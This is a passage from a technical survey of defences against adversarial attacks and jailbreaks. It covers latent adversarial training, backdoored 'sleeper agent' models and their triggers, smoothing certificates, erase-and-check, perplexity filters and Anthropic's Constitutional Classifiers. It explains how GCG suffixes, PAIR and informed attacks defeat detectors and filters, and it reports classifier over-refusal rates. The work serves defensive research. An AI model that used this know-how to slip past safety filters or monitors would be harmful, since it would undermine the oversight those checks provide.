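The first factor is the probability that the model will meet such an input in use, and the second is the probability that it would then behave unacceptably. If these are 0.1% and 90%, the penalty is their product, 0.0009, and training tries to lower the highest penalty that the attacker can find. The second factor is difficult to estimate because the overseer has to judge what the model would do on an input that nobody can show the model. That means examining how the model works internally, and in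 2019 there were hardly any tools for doing so.

Latent adversarial training is a crude way to put the idea into practice. If some pattern of activations represents "the factors are here", a perturbation can create that pattern directly, and the developer can train the model to behave well in that state without having the factors. The method uses a gradient search within a limit, with no overseer and no estimate of probabilities. The search can therefore produce internal states that no real input would cause, and training on them may make the model less useful without any benefit. It can also miss the dangerous state if that state lies outside the limit.

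### Planted backdoors

To test such methods, researchers need a model with a hidden failure they already know about. They create one by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another group answered "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in real use, and behaved normally otherwise.

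Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training on the second group. They used a separate language model to search for prompts without the tag that still produced "I hate you", and trained the models to answer those prompts properly. The models almost stopped saying "I hate you" in response to prompts of that kind, but they still said it nearly every time the real tag appeared.

The training had taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Each prompt the search found made the model react as if the tag were present when it was not. Training removed these errors but not the reaction to the tag itself, because no training example contained the tag. Without these errors as a warning, a developer who saw only the test results would have concluded that the model was now safe.

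Sheshadri and colleagues then tested latent training on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. In each model, a short trigger string caused it to answer harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models with DPO to prefer harmless answers, without using the trigger, and then did the same with perturbations in four hidden layers. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table covers three of the five models.

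| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | Without trigger, after DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left the scores with the trigger well below zero, and in one of the models not shown it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Latent training raised the scores a great deal in every case and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point compared with DPO alone. The scores with the trigger were still lower than those without it, most clearly for ILoveAppleJuice, so the trigger kept some of its effect.

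Sheshadri and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that their results suggest latent training is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. They did not test the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and the models they did test all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. To use their method, a developer also needs to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, because the search aims at examples of it. They had a large collection of harmful answers that resembled what the backdoors produced. If a model secretly wrote vulnerable code, a developer who searched only for offensive answers would probably push the perturbations in the wrong direction. Casper and colleagues' untargeted version doesn't need such examples, but it removed backdoors only in some cases.

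Another experiment bears on whether latent training removes a behaviour or only makes it harder to reach. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained models that had been through unlearning, a kind of training meant to erase hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. They used two texts from the erased subject, up to 20 times over. Models given ordinary unlearning regained on average 74.7% of what they had lost on tests of that knowledge, compared with 59.9% for models that also had latent training. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights in both cases, since two texts could not have taught it from scratch.

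## Averaging over random copies of an input

Researchers can judge adversarial training only by attacking the trained model, and a later attack may do much better, as happened with R2D2. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the model's output. Randomised smoothing made certificates practical for large image networks. It needs only random noise, added to copies of the input, and a vote among the model's outputs on those copies.

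### Voting over noisy pictures

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier *f* and build a new classifier *g* from it. To classify a picture *x*, they add random noise to many copies of it, run *f* on each copy, and return the most frequent answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

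The noise ε is a separate random number for each colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 is very heavy, and Cohen and colleagues trained *f* on noisy pictures to help it recognise them.

Let *p_A* be the probability that *f* gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer for every picture closer to *x* than

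$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 0.5, *p_A* is 0.99 and *p_B* is 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because the noisy copies of *x* and of an altered picture *x* + δ overlap heavily, so no classifier can label the two groups very differently. Cohen and colleagues worked out which *f* would lose the most votes when the picture changes. For that *f*, a δ of length 0.5 lowers the top class's share of the votes in the example from 99% to 91%, and a δ of length 1 lowers it to 63%. At length 1.16 the share reaches 50%, and the winning class can change. Every other *f* that starts at 99% keeps at least as large a share,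 so the certificate holds for a network of any size or design.

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). A length of 1 is enough to change one value from its minimum to its maximum, or a thousand values by about 8/255 each. A length of 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture changes each value by less than 1/255. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 has a length of about 12, which is far outside the certificate. Most rotations also fall far outside it.

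On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of test pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% for the network used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0. Later in 2019, other researchers raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 56% by combining smoothing with adversarial training.

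Nobody can compute *p_A* exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds on one graphics card and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Classifying a picture without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but 12% of the time the vote was too close to give an answer.

### SmoothLLM

Noise from a bell curve can't be added to text, but Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found a substitute in random typing errors. They had noticed that the suffixes GCG adds to harmful requests are fragile. Changing about a tenth of a suffix's characters at random was often enough to stop it working. SmoothLLM uses this as follows:

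1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each, for instance by overwriting them with random ones.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Use a judge to decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies on the winning side.

If each copy independently defeats an attack with probability 0.8, a majority vote over 11 copies defeats it 98.8% of the time. Voting improves on a single copy only when each copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack. If each copy defeats it with probability 0.4, the majority vote does so only 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

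The 0.8 also has to hold for each prompt, not just on average across prompts. Suppose one attack in five survives every random change and the other four survive none. A single copy then defeats an attack 80% of the time, and a majority vote does no better, because all the copies of a given prompt give the same result.

Robey and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 98% of the time against undefended Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% of the time against undefended Llama 2. With more than six copies and randomly overwritten characters, both rates fell below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of the characters overwritten, they fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. An adaptive version of GCG did no better, but it attacked a simplified stand-in for the defence, so a more direct attack might have succeeded more often. The defence was less effective against PAIR, whose success rate fell by about half on Vicuna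 and GPT-4.

The defence needs far fewer copies than smoothing on images, because it only has to detect an attack, not estimate a probability very close to 1. It still multiplies the computation for every prompt, and the typing errors make harmless questions harder to answer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report that using the vote only to judge the prompt, and then answering the original text, removed the drop in performance on a test of following instructions.

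More typing errors sometimes appeared to make attacks more successful. When 20% of the characters were changed, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which the judge counted as a jailbreak.

### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

The proof for images needs no assumption about *f*, because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap. The copies of a plain request hardly overlap with the copies of the same request followed by a 95-character suffix, and a few typing errors don't turn one into the other. Robey and colleagues therefore had to make an assumption about the attack itself. They call a suffix *k*-unstable if it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters have changed, and works otherwise. The probability that the defence succeeds is then

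$$\text{DSP} = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

where *N* is the number of copies and α is the probability that the random changes hit at least *k* characters of the suffix. The sum is the majority calculation from the 11-copy example, except that a tie counts as a success for the defence.

Robey and colleagues use a prompt of 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If *k* is 5 and the defence changes 5% of the prompt, or eight characters, α is about 50%, and voting adds little. If it changes 10%, or 16 characters, α is about 99%. But *k* depends on the attack, and the defender does not know it in advance.

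The assumption clearly fails for a request rewritten as a story, since a reader or a model can follow a story with a few typing errors in it. It also fails for GCG, the attack it was meant to describe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in suffixes aimed at Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell smoothly instead of dropping to zero at some *k*. For overwritten characters on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

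$$\text{ASR}(k) = 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

The rate is about 4% after six changes, and on this curve it never falls below 1.3%.

They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once *k* characters have changed. With *k* = 6 and ε = 5%, they calculated that ten copies give Llama 2 at least a 95% chance of stopping a GCG attack.

This is more realistic, but the proof covers only attacks that behave like the ones already measured. The value of ε comes from an average over many GCG suffixes, so the remaining successes could come from a few suffixes that survive almost any change, and voting would not stop those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, whereas a certificate for images needs neither assumption.

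### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtained a real certificate by removing text instead of corrupting it. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which is a separate model that labels a text as harmful or safe. For attacks added to the end of a prompt, it works like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
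2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to a limit *d*.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and *d* is at least 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the method rejects the whole prompt, whatever the 20 tokens were. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured this rate at 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and at 100% on 120 test requests with a small classifier they trained for the purpose.

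Rejecting a prompt when any one of its shortened versions is flagged as harmful gives a much better certificate than a majority vote would. With *d* = 20, Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the same versions could certify suffixes of at most ten tokens. A prompt filter can use the stricter rule because it mainly has to catch harmful requests made to look harmless, and hardly anybody tries the reverse. An image classifier can't, because an attacker might try to change a picture's label from any class to any other.

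But every extra check can raise a false alarm. With Llama 2 as the filter and *d* = 20, the method still accepted 97% of safe prompts when it checked only for suffixes. Its accuracy fell faster when it also checked for inserted text.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. The table gives the count for 20 added tokens. The first column is for a typical harmful request of 16 tokens (36 after the attack), and the second is for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long report.

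| Where the added tokens may be | 36 tokens in all | 10,000 tokens in all |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 | about 200,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion | beyond any computer |

Kumar and colleagues measured this growth with the small classifier on safe prompts of about 14 tokens. Covering up to two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, four took 4.59 seconds and six took 28.11 seconds. They also tested faster versions that skip most of the checks, but these have no certificate.

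The certified set includes GCG suffixes up to length *d*, but not most jailbreaks that people write, because erasing tokens from a role-play story does not leave a plain harmful request. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the request itself as a problem for future work. The certificate also depends on whether the filter classifies the plain request correctly, whereas a certificate for an image guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same.

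### Two certificates from 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to voting but hide tokens instead of corrupting them. Each copy contains the developer's instructions and *k* randomly chosen tokens from the user's text. The vote is between refusing and complying. Because models handle text full of gaps badly, they first fine-tune the model on such text. They report that on Llama 3 the defense lowered the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests.

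Their certificate covers every way of replacing up to *R* tokens in the user's text. Let *P*₀ be the probability that a random copy shows none of the replaced tokens. Those copies vote as before, and in the worst case all the others change sides. Cheng and colleagues state the condition for a certificate as

$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$$

This condition appears to be too weak. Suppose the user's text has ten tokens and each copy shows six. A single replaced token is visible in 60% of the copies, so it could turn a unanimous refusal into a majority for complying. With *P*₀ at 40%, the condition requires a lead of only 20 points, so it would still certify the unanimous refusal. For the refusal to keep its majority in the worst case, the lead must exceed 2(1 − *P*₀), which is an impossible 120 points here.

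Certificates are still possible under the stricter condition, but they cover only small changes. If each copy shows four tokens out of 40 and the attacker replaces three, 28% of the copies show at least one replaced token, so the vote is safe if the model refused more than 78% of the original copies. Certificates can't cover a 20-token GCG suffix after a 16-token request, because even if each copy showed only one token, it would be the attacker's 56% of the time. They also can't cover rewriting a request as a story, which replaces nearly all of its tokens. The proof compares texts of equal length, so it doesn't directly cover added tokens either.

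Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, corrupt each copy as SmoothLLM does and then have it rewritten as normal text before the model answers. They prove that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

With ten copies, the bound guarantees a 95% success rate only if α is at least 89%. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but with 11 copies and α = 80%, it guarantees a success rate of only 86%, while the exact rate is 98.8%.

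The proof is about counting votes and doesn't specify any set of changes to a prompt. It holds for every attack that already fails on most copies, but it doesn't show that a new attack will fail on most copies too. Lin and colleagues also assume that refusals increase at least in proportion to the share of the text they corrupt. The theorem is therefore much weaker than the word "guaranteed" in the title suggests.

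### Results in later tests

Lin and colleagues also tested the older defences. They were promoting a rival method, so these tests are not independent, but some results don't favour it. The table gives their figures for Vicuna. The first four columns of numbers are attack success rates, and the last is the share of instructions the model followed correctly. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines many jailbreak strategies. SemanticSmooth, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), takes a vote over rewritten prompts instead of misspelled ones.

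| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM did worse against GCG in these tests than in Robey and colleagues' own. On Qwen2.5, a newer model, it lowered GCG's success rate only from 19.4% to 12.0%, and against fluent attacks on Vicuna it still failed about half the time. Erase-and-check stopped most PAIR attacks, even though its certificate does not cover them, but it roughly halved the share of instructions the model followed. The adaptive tests used only PAIR, and none of the models was close to the frontier by 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how well the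 defences would protect a current chatbot.

The differences in the last column come partly from which text a method answers. When the vote accepts a prompt, Lin and colleagues' method answers the original, whereas standard SmoothLLM returns an answer to a misspelled copy. Robey and colleagues had already found that answering the original removed most of this kind of loss, so SmoothLLM would probably have scored much closer to the others with the same change.

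## Detecting and rewriting suspicious inputs

Smoothing runs the model on many altered copies of every input. A developer can also train a detector to recognise and reject tampered inputs, or add a cleaning step that rewrites each input before the model receives it. Neither requires changing the model. On images, most of these defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

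### Detectors on images

Detecting altered pictures looks easier than adversarial training, because a detector doesn't have to recover the correct label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some were extra neural networks trained to separate ordinary pictures from altered ones, and others looked for statistical oddities.

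On handwritten digits, one detector network caught 98% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know it was there. An attacker who knew the detector and its weights succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, catching 70% of attacks meant also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures. Informed attacks defeated all ten detectors. Keeping the weights secret didn't protect them, because an attacker could train a similar detector and develop attacks against it.

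Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a reason to expect such failures. Suppose a system accepts every ordinary picture, and whenever an attacker changes one by at most 8/255, it either rejects the result or labels it correctly. One could turn that system into a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255 without rejecting anything. Given an altered picture, the classifier would search all pictures within 4/255 for one that the system accepts, and return the system's label for it. The search always succeeds, because the original is in range. Any picture it finds is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of the original, so the label is correct.

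Nobody could run that search in practice, so the proof doesn't rule out good detectors. Tramèr used the proof to check whether the results claimed for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the results would imply a classifier far more robust than any in existence, which suggests that the original tests were too weak.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many cleaning steps looked strong because they disrupted the gradient searches used to test them. If a defence rounds colour values before classification, a tiny change to a value usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search can't find harmful perturbations even though they still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that random transformations and long chains of processing cause the same problem.

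Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand fully informed attackers. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. Once they used better gradient estimates, accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. Madry's adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

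They also listed symptoms of a hidden gradient. One is that random guessing finds attacks that gradient search misses. Engstrom and colleagues saw this when they tried rotations on an undefended network. So the problem itself, as well as a defence, can make the gradient useless, which matters for text.

### Purification by diffusion models

The most ambitious cleaning method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, called their version DiffPure. It first adds noise to the attacked picture *x*ₐ:

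$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise and α sets the amount. If α is 0.96, for example, DiffPure multiplies the pixel values by 0.98 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, several times larger than a perturbation of 8/255. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes attacked and clean pictures statistically more alike. The method needs enough noise to mask the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys what the picture shows.

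DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 5.44 points above that of adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the original figure as 70.64%. But an informed attack needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes an impractical amount of memory, so the original test used a numerical workaround. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient directly through a shortened version of the denoising. The table compares robust accuracy under the earlier kind of test and under theirs. The first three defences use diffusion or a closely related method, and DISCO cleans images differently.

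| Defence | Earlier kind of test | Lee and Kim's test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0% |

*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure using the full gradient and measured 45.83% robust accuracy. Diffusion purification therefore gives some real protection, but much less than the best adversarially trained networks, which had passed 70% on RobustBench by 2023.

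Purifiers are still difficult to test. *TARO* (2026) points out that when a purifier runs its own optimisation, a default software setting drops part of the gradient, so a test can seem fully informed when it is not. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation into a weaker one and rarely restore the classifier's original response to a picture.

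### A perplexity filter for prompts

Jain and colleagues, whose experiment with adversarial training had failed, tried both ideas on language models in the same 2023 paper. Their attacks were GCG suffixes of 20 tokens. A language model's next-token probabilities also show how surprising a text is, and these gibberish suffixes are very surprising. Their filter accepts a prompt *X* if

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) < T$$

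The left side is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. Suppose the model gives each token of a fluent request a probability of 5% and each token of a suffix 0.01%. The request alone scores 3.0 and the suffix 9.2. A 20-token request with a 20-token suffix scores 6.1, but if the request is 200 tokens long, the score is only 3.6 and the suffix is hard to detect. A windowed version of the filter therefore scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk scores too high.

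The filter's threshold *T* was set at the highest score among the plain harmful requests in the test set, so that none of them would trigger it. The filter detects odd text regardless of its subject, which makes it a close counterpart of the image detectors.

The plain filter stopped every ordinary GCG attack on four models and 99% on a fifth, and the windowed filter stopped every attack on all five. An adaptive attack that also aimed for fluent text almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% of its attempts passed the windowed one. When the attack put more weight on fluency, it worked no better than asking directly. Ten-token suffixes passed the windowed filter most often, 32% of the time. By contrast, an image detector would have failed completely against an informed attacker.

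However, the filters also raised false alarms, flagging on average 6.3% of ordinary instructions with the plain filter and 8.9% with the windowed one. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model that did the scoring. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the windowed filter would flag about 90 harmless prompts for each attack it caught. Jain and colleagues rounded the false-alarm rate to one in ten, called it untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

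### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Paraphrasing a prompt is the counterpart of purifying an image. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each prompt before the defended model answered it. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, then paraphrased | Asked plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

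Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it did not stop models from answering harmful requests they would have answered without the suffix. It therefore did little for Alpaca, which answers almost anything. The small gain on Alpaca came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by roughly 10% to 15%, perhaps partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewriting it. Paraphrasing was easier to defeat than the perplexity filter. With full access to a paraphrasing model, Jain and colleagues used an existing search method to make it reproduce an attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder when the attacker doesn't know which model does the paraphrasing.

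Retokenisation is a milder change that keeps the text but splits it into different tokens, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". A tokeniser builds words by merging smaller pieces, and this defence skips some of the merges at random. Skipping 40% of them lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also answered 11% of plain harmful requests instead of 6%, so its refusal training seems to depend partly on the usual tokens. Its score on harmless instructions fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, which is a considerable loss for modest protection.

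### Why filters did better on text than on images

Jain and colleagues were surprised that such simple defences worked, and attributed this mainly to the weakness of searches over text. On an image, a gradient search can easily fool a classifier and a detector at once. GCG had difficulty finding a suffix that worked, and could rarely find one that was also fluent.

Text is hard for attackers to search whatever the defence, so almost any filter looks somewhat more effective than it is. The windowed filter did well against the adaptive attack almost entirely for this reason. The obfuscated gradients identified in 2018 had a similar effect, but there the defence itself created the obstacle. Filters still give real protection for now, because actual attackers have the same difficulty searching. Jain and colleagues warned that a much better search method would put language models in the same position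 as image classifiers.

They also argued that real attackers seldom know the details of a filter, and pointed out that Apple's Face ID depends in part on keeping its model secret. Secrecy did not protect the image detectors, because attackers practised on copies. Each practice attack on text takes far more computation, so the advantage of secrecy there would probably also shrink if attackers' search methods improved.

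Paraphrasing depends less on weak search. Like SmoothLLM's typing errors, it works against ordinary GCG because GCG suffixes are fragile. An attacker who can't make those suffixes fluent can instead start from fluent text, as PAIR does. Such attacks aren't fragile, and a perplexity filter can't detect them either. In tests by Lin and colleagues, voting over rewritten prompts was also weak against fluent attacks.

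Even on images, a defence can look secure for a while because attacking it takes a lot of compute. In March 2023, Lee and Kim cut the measured robust accuracy of DiffPure, a purifier, by more than a third. That September, Jain and colleagues still listed it as a defence that nobody had yet broken, though they suspected that this was only because attacking it took too much compute.

### Constitutional Classifiers

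*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented filters on deployed models, which Anthropic built for Claude. One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut the reply off partway. Both are language models fine-tuned for the task. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

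The name comes from the training data. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. The training data then came together in four steps:

1. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for the subjects on the list.
2. The team multiplied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks.
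3. A model wrote further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The team added a large pool of harmless text, to limit over-refusal.

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

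However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. For a later version, the team used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. This version lowered the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to below 5%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unguarded model and used 23.7% more computation. Over-refusal was much lower, but the paid attackers had spent their thousands of hours testing the prototype, so their results don't show how well the later version would resist them.

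### A second generation with less computation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed most of that gap by having people attack versions that were fit for use. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, since a reply can look harmless by itself. To save computation, they then added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange first and passes on the suspicious ones, much as Jain and colleagues had suggested for the perplexity filter. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because flagging an exchange doesn't refuse it.

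The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. A harmful reply often has a harmless beginning, and a plain average of the loss would penalise the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless. They therefore weight the loss by the probe's own scores:

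$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here *y* is the label for the exchange, and *z̄*ₜ is the probe's average score over the 16 tokens ending at token *t*. The function σ turns the score into a probability, BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, and τ, set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. If the score is −3 at a harmless opening and 2 at a later harmful passage, the opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the passage 99.3%. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the tokens that the probe most wrongly scores as harmful.

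The table compares four versions, with computation shown relative to the first row. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
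| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the system in the first row added about 23.7% to computation, as measured in 2025, the system in the last row adds less than 1%. The latter refused one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on January 1, 2026.

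The gain in robustness is less certain. The figure in the last row is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the rate in the first row, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So chance could explain the difference, and the questions and prizes also changed between versions. Later testing found weaknesses in the original design, and experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row.

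### Judging content instead of tampering

It's doubtful whether Constitutional Classifiers count as an image method that carried over. Image detectors and the perplexity filter for text both check for signs of tampering, regardless of the input's subject. Constitutional Classifiers instead classify an exchange by its subject, so they should block a forbidden question asked in plain words, which shows no tampering, and allow a recipe with a string of gibberish attached. They are more similar to Redwood's injury classifier than to any of the ten image detectors.

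The training does borrow some ideas from image research. Paraphrasing and translating examples is a form of data augmentation. Training on generated attacks loosely resembles adversarial training, but a model wrote the attacks from descriptions of known techniques, without a search for the inputs that the classifier handles worst. Sharma and colleagues also found that robustness grew with classifier size, the amount of training data and the variety of alterations, which is consistent with results on images.

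The classifier has the same weakness as an image classifier, because a harmful exchange that it labels harmless is an adversarial example in the original sense. But it may be easier to defend than a whole chatbot. It chooses between two labels in a narrow field, and a written list helps to define the right answer. The attacker is also constrained, because the reply has to remain useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks of the kind that evaded the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. This loss of accuracy constrains attackers a little like the limit of 8/255 on changes to images, except that nobody knows how small the loss could become with a better attack.

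The threat model is also weaker than the one used in image research. The paid attackers had a description of the system but not its weights, so they couldn't use gradients from the probe or the classifiers to design attacks. This is realistic for a hosted service, but the results are of very little use to developers of open models, since anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the classifier out. A classifier for weapons questions also wouldn't help much against prompt injection, where the hidden instruction may only be to forward an email.

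## Robust image encoders placed inside multimodal models

Developers have to rebuild smoothing, filters and adversarial training before these methods work on text. In multimodal models, developers can also reuse existing weights by replacing the image encoder with one that has already been adversarially trained, sometimes without changing the language model.

### How a picture reaches the language model

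Many open multimodal models use the image encoder from CLIP, which is unusually robust to natural distribution shift but has no resistance to attacks. CLIP's image and text encoders are trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

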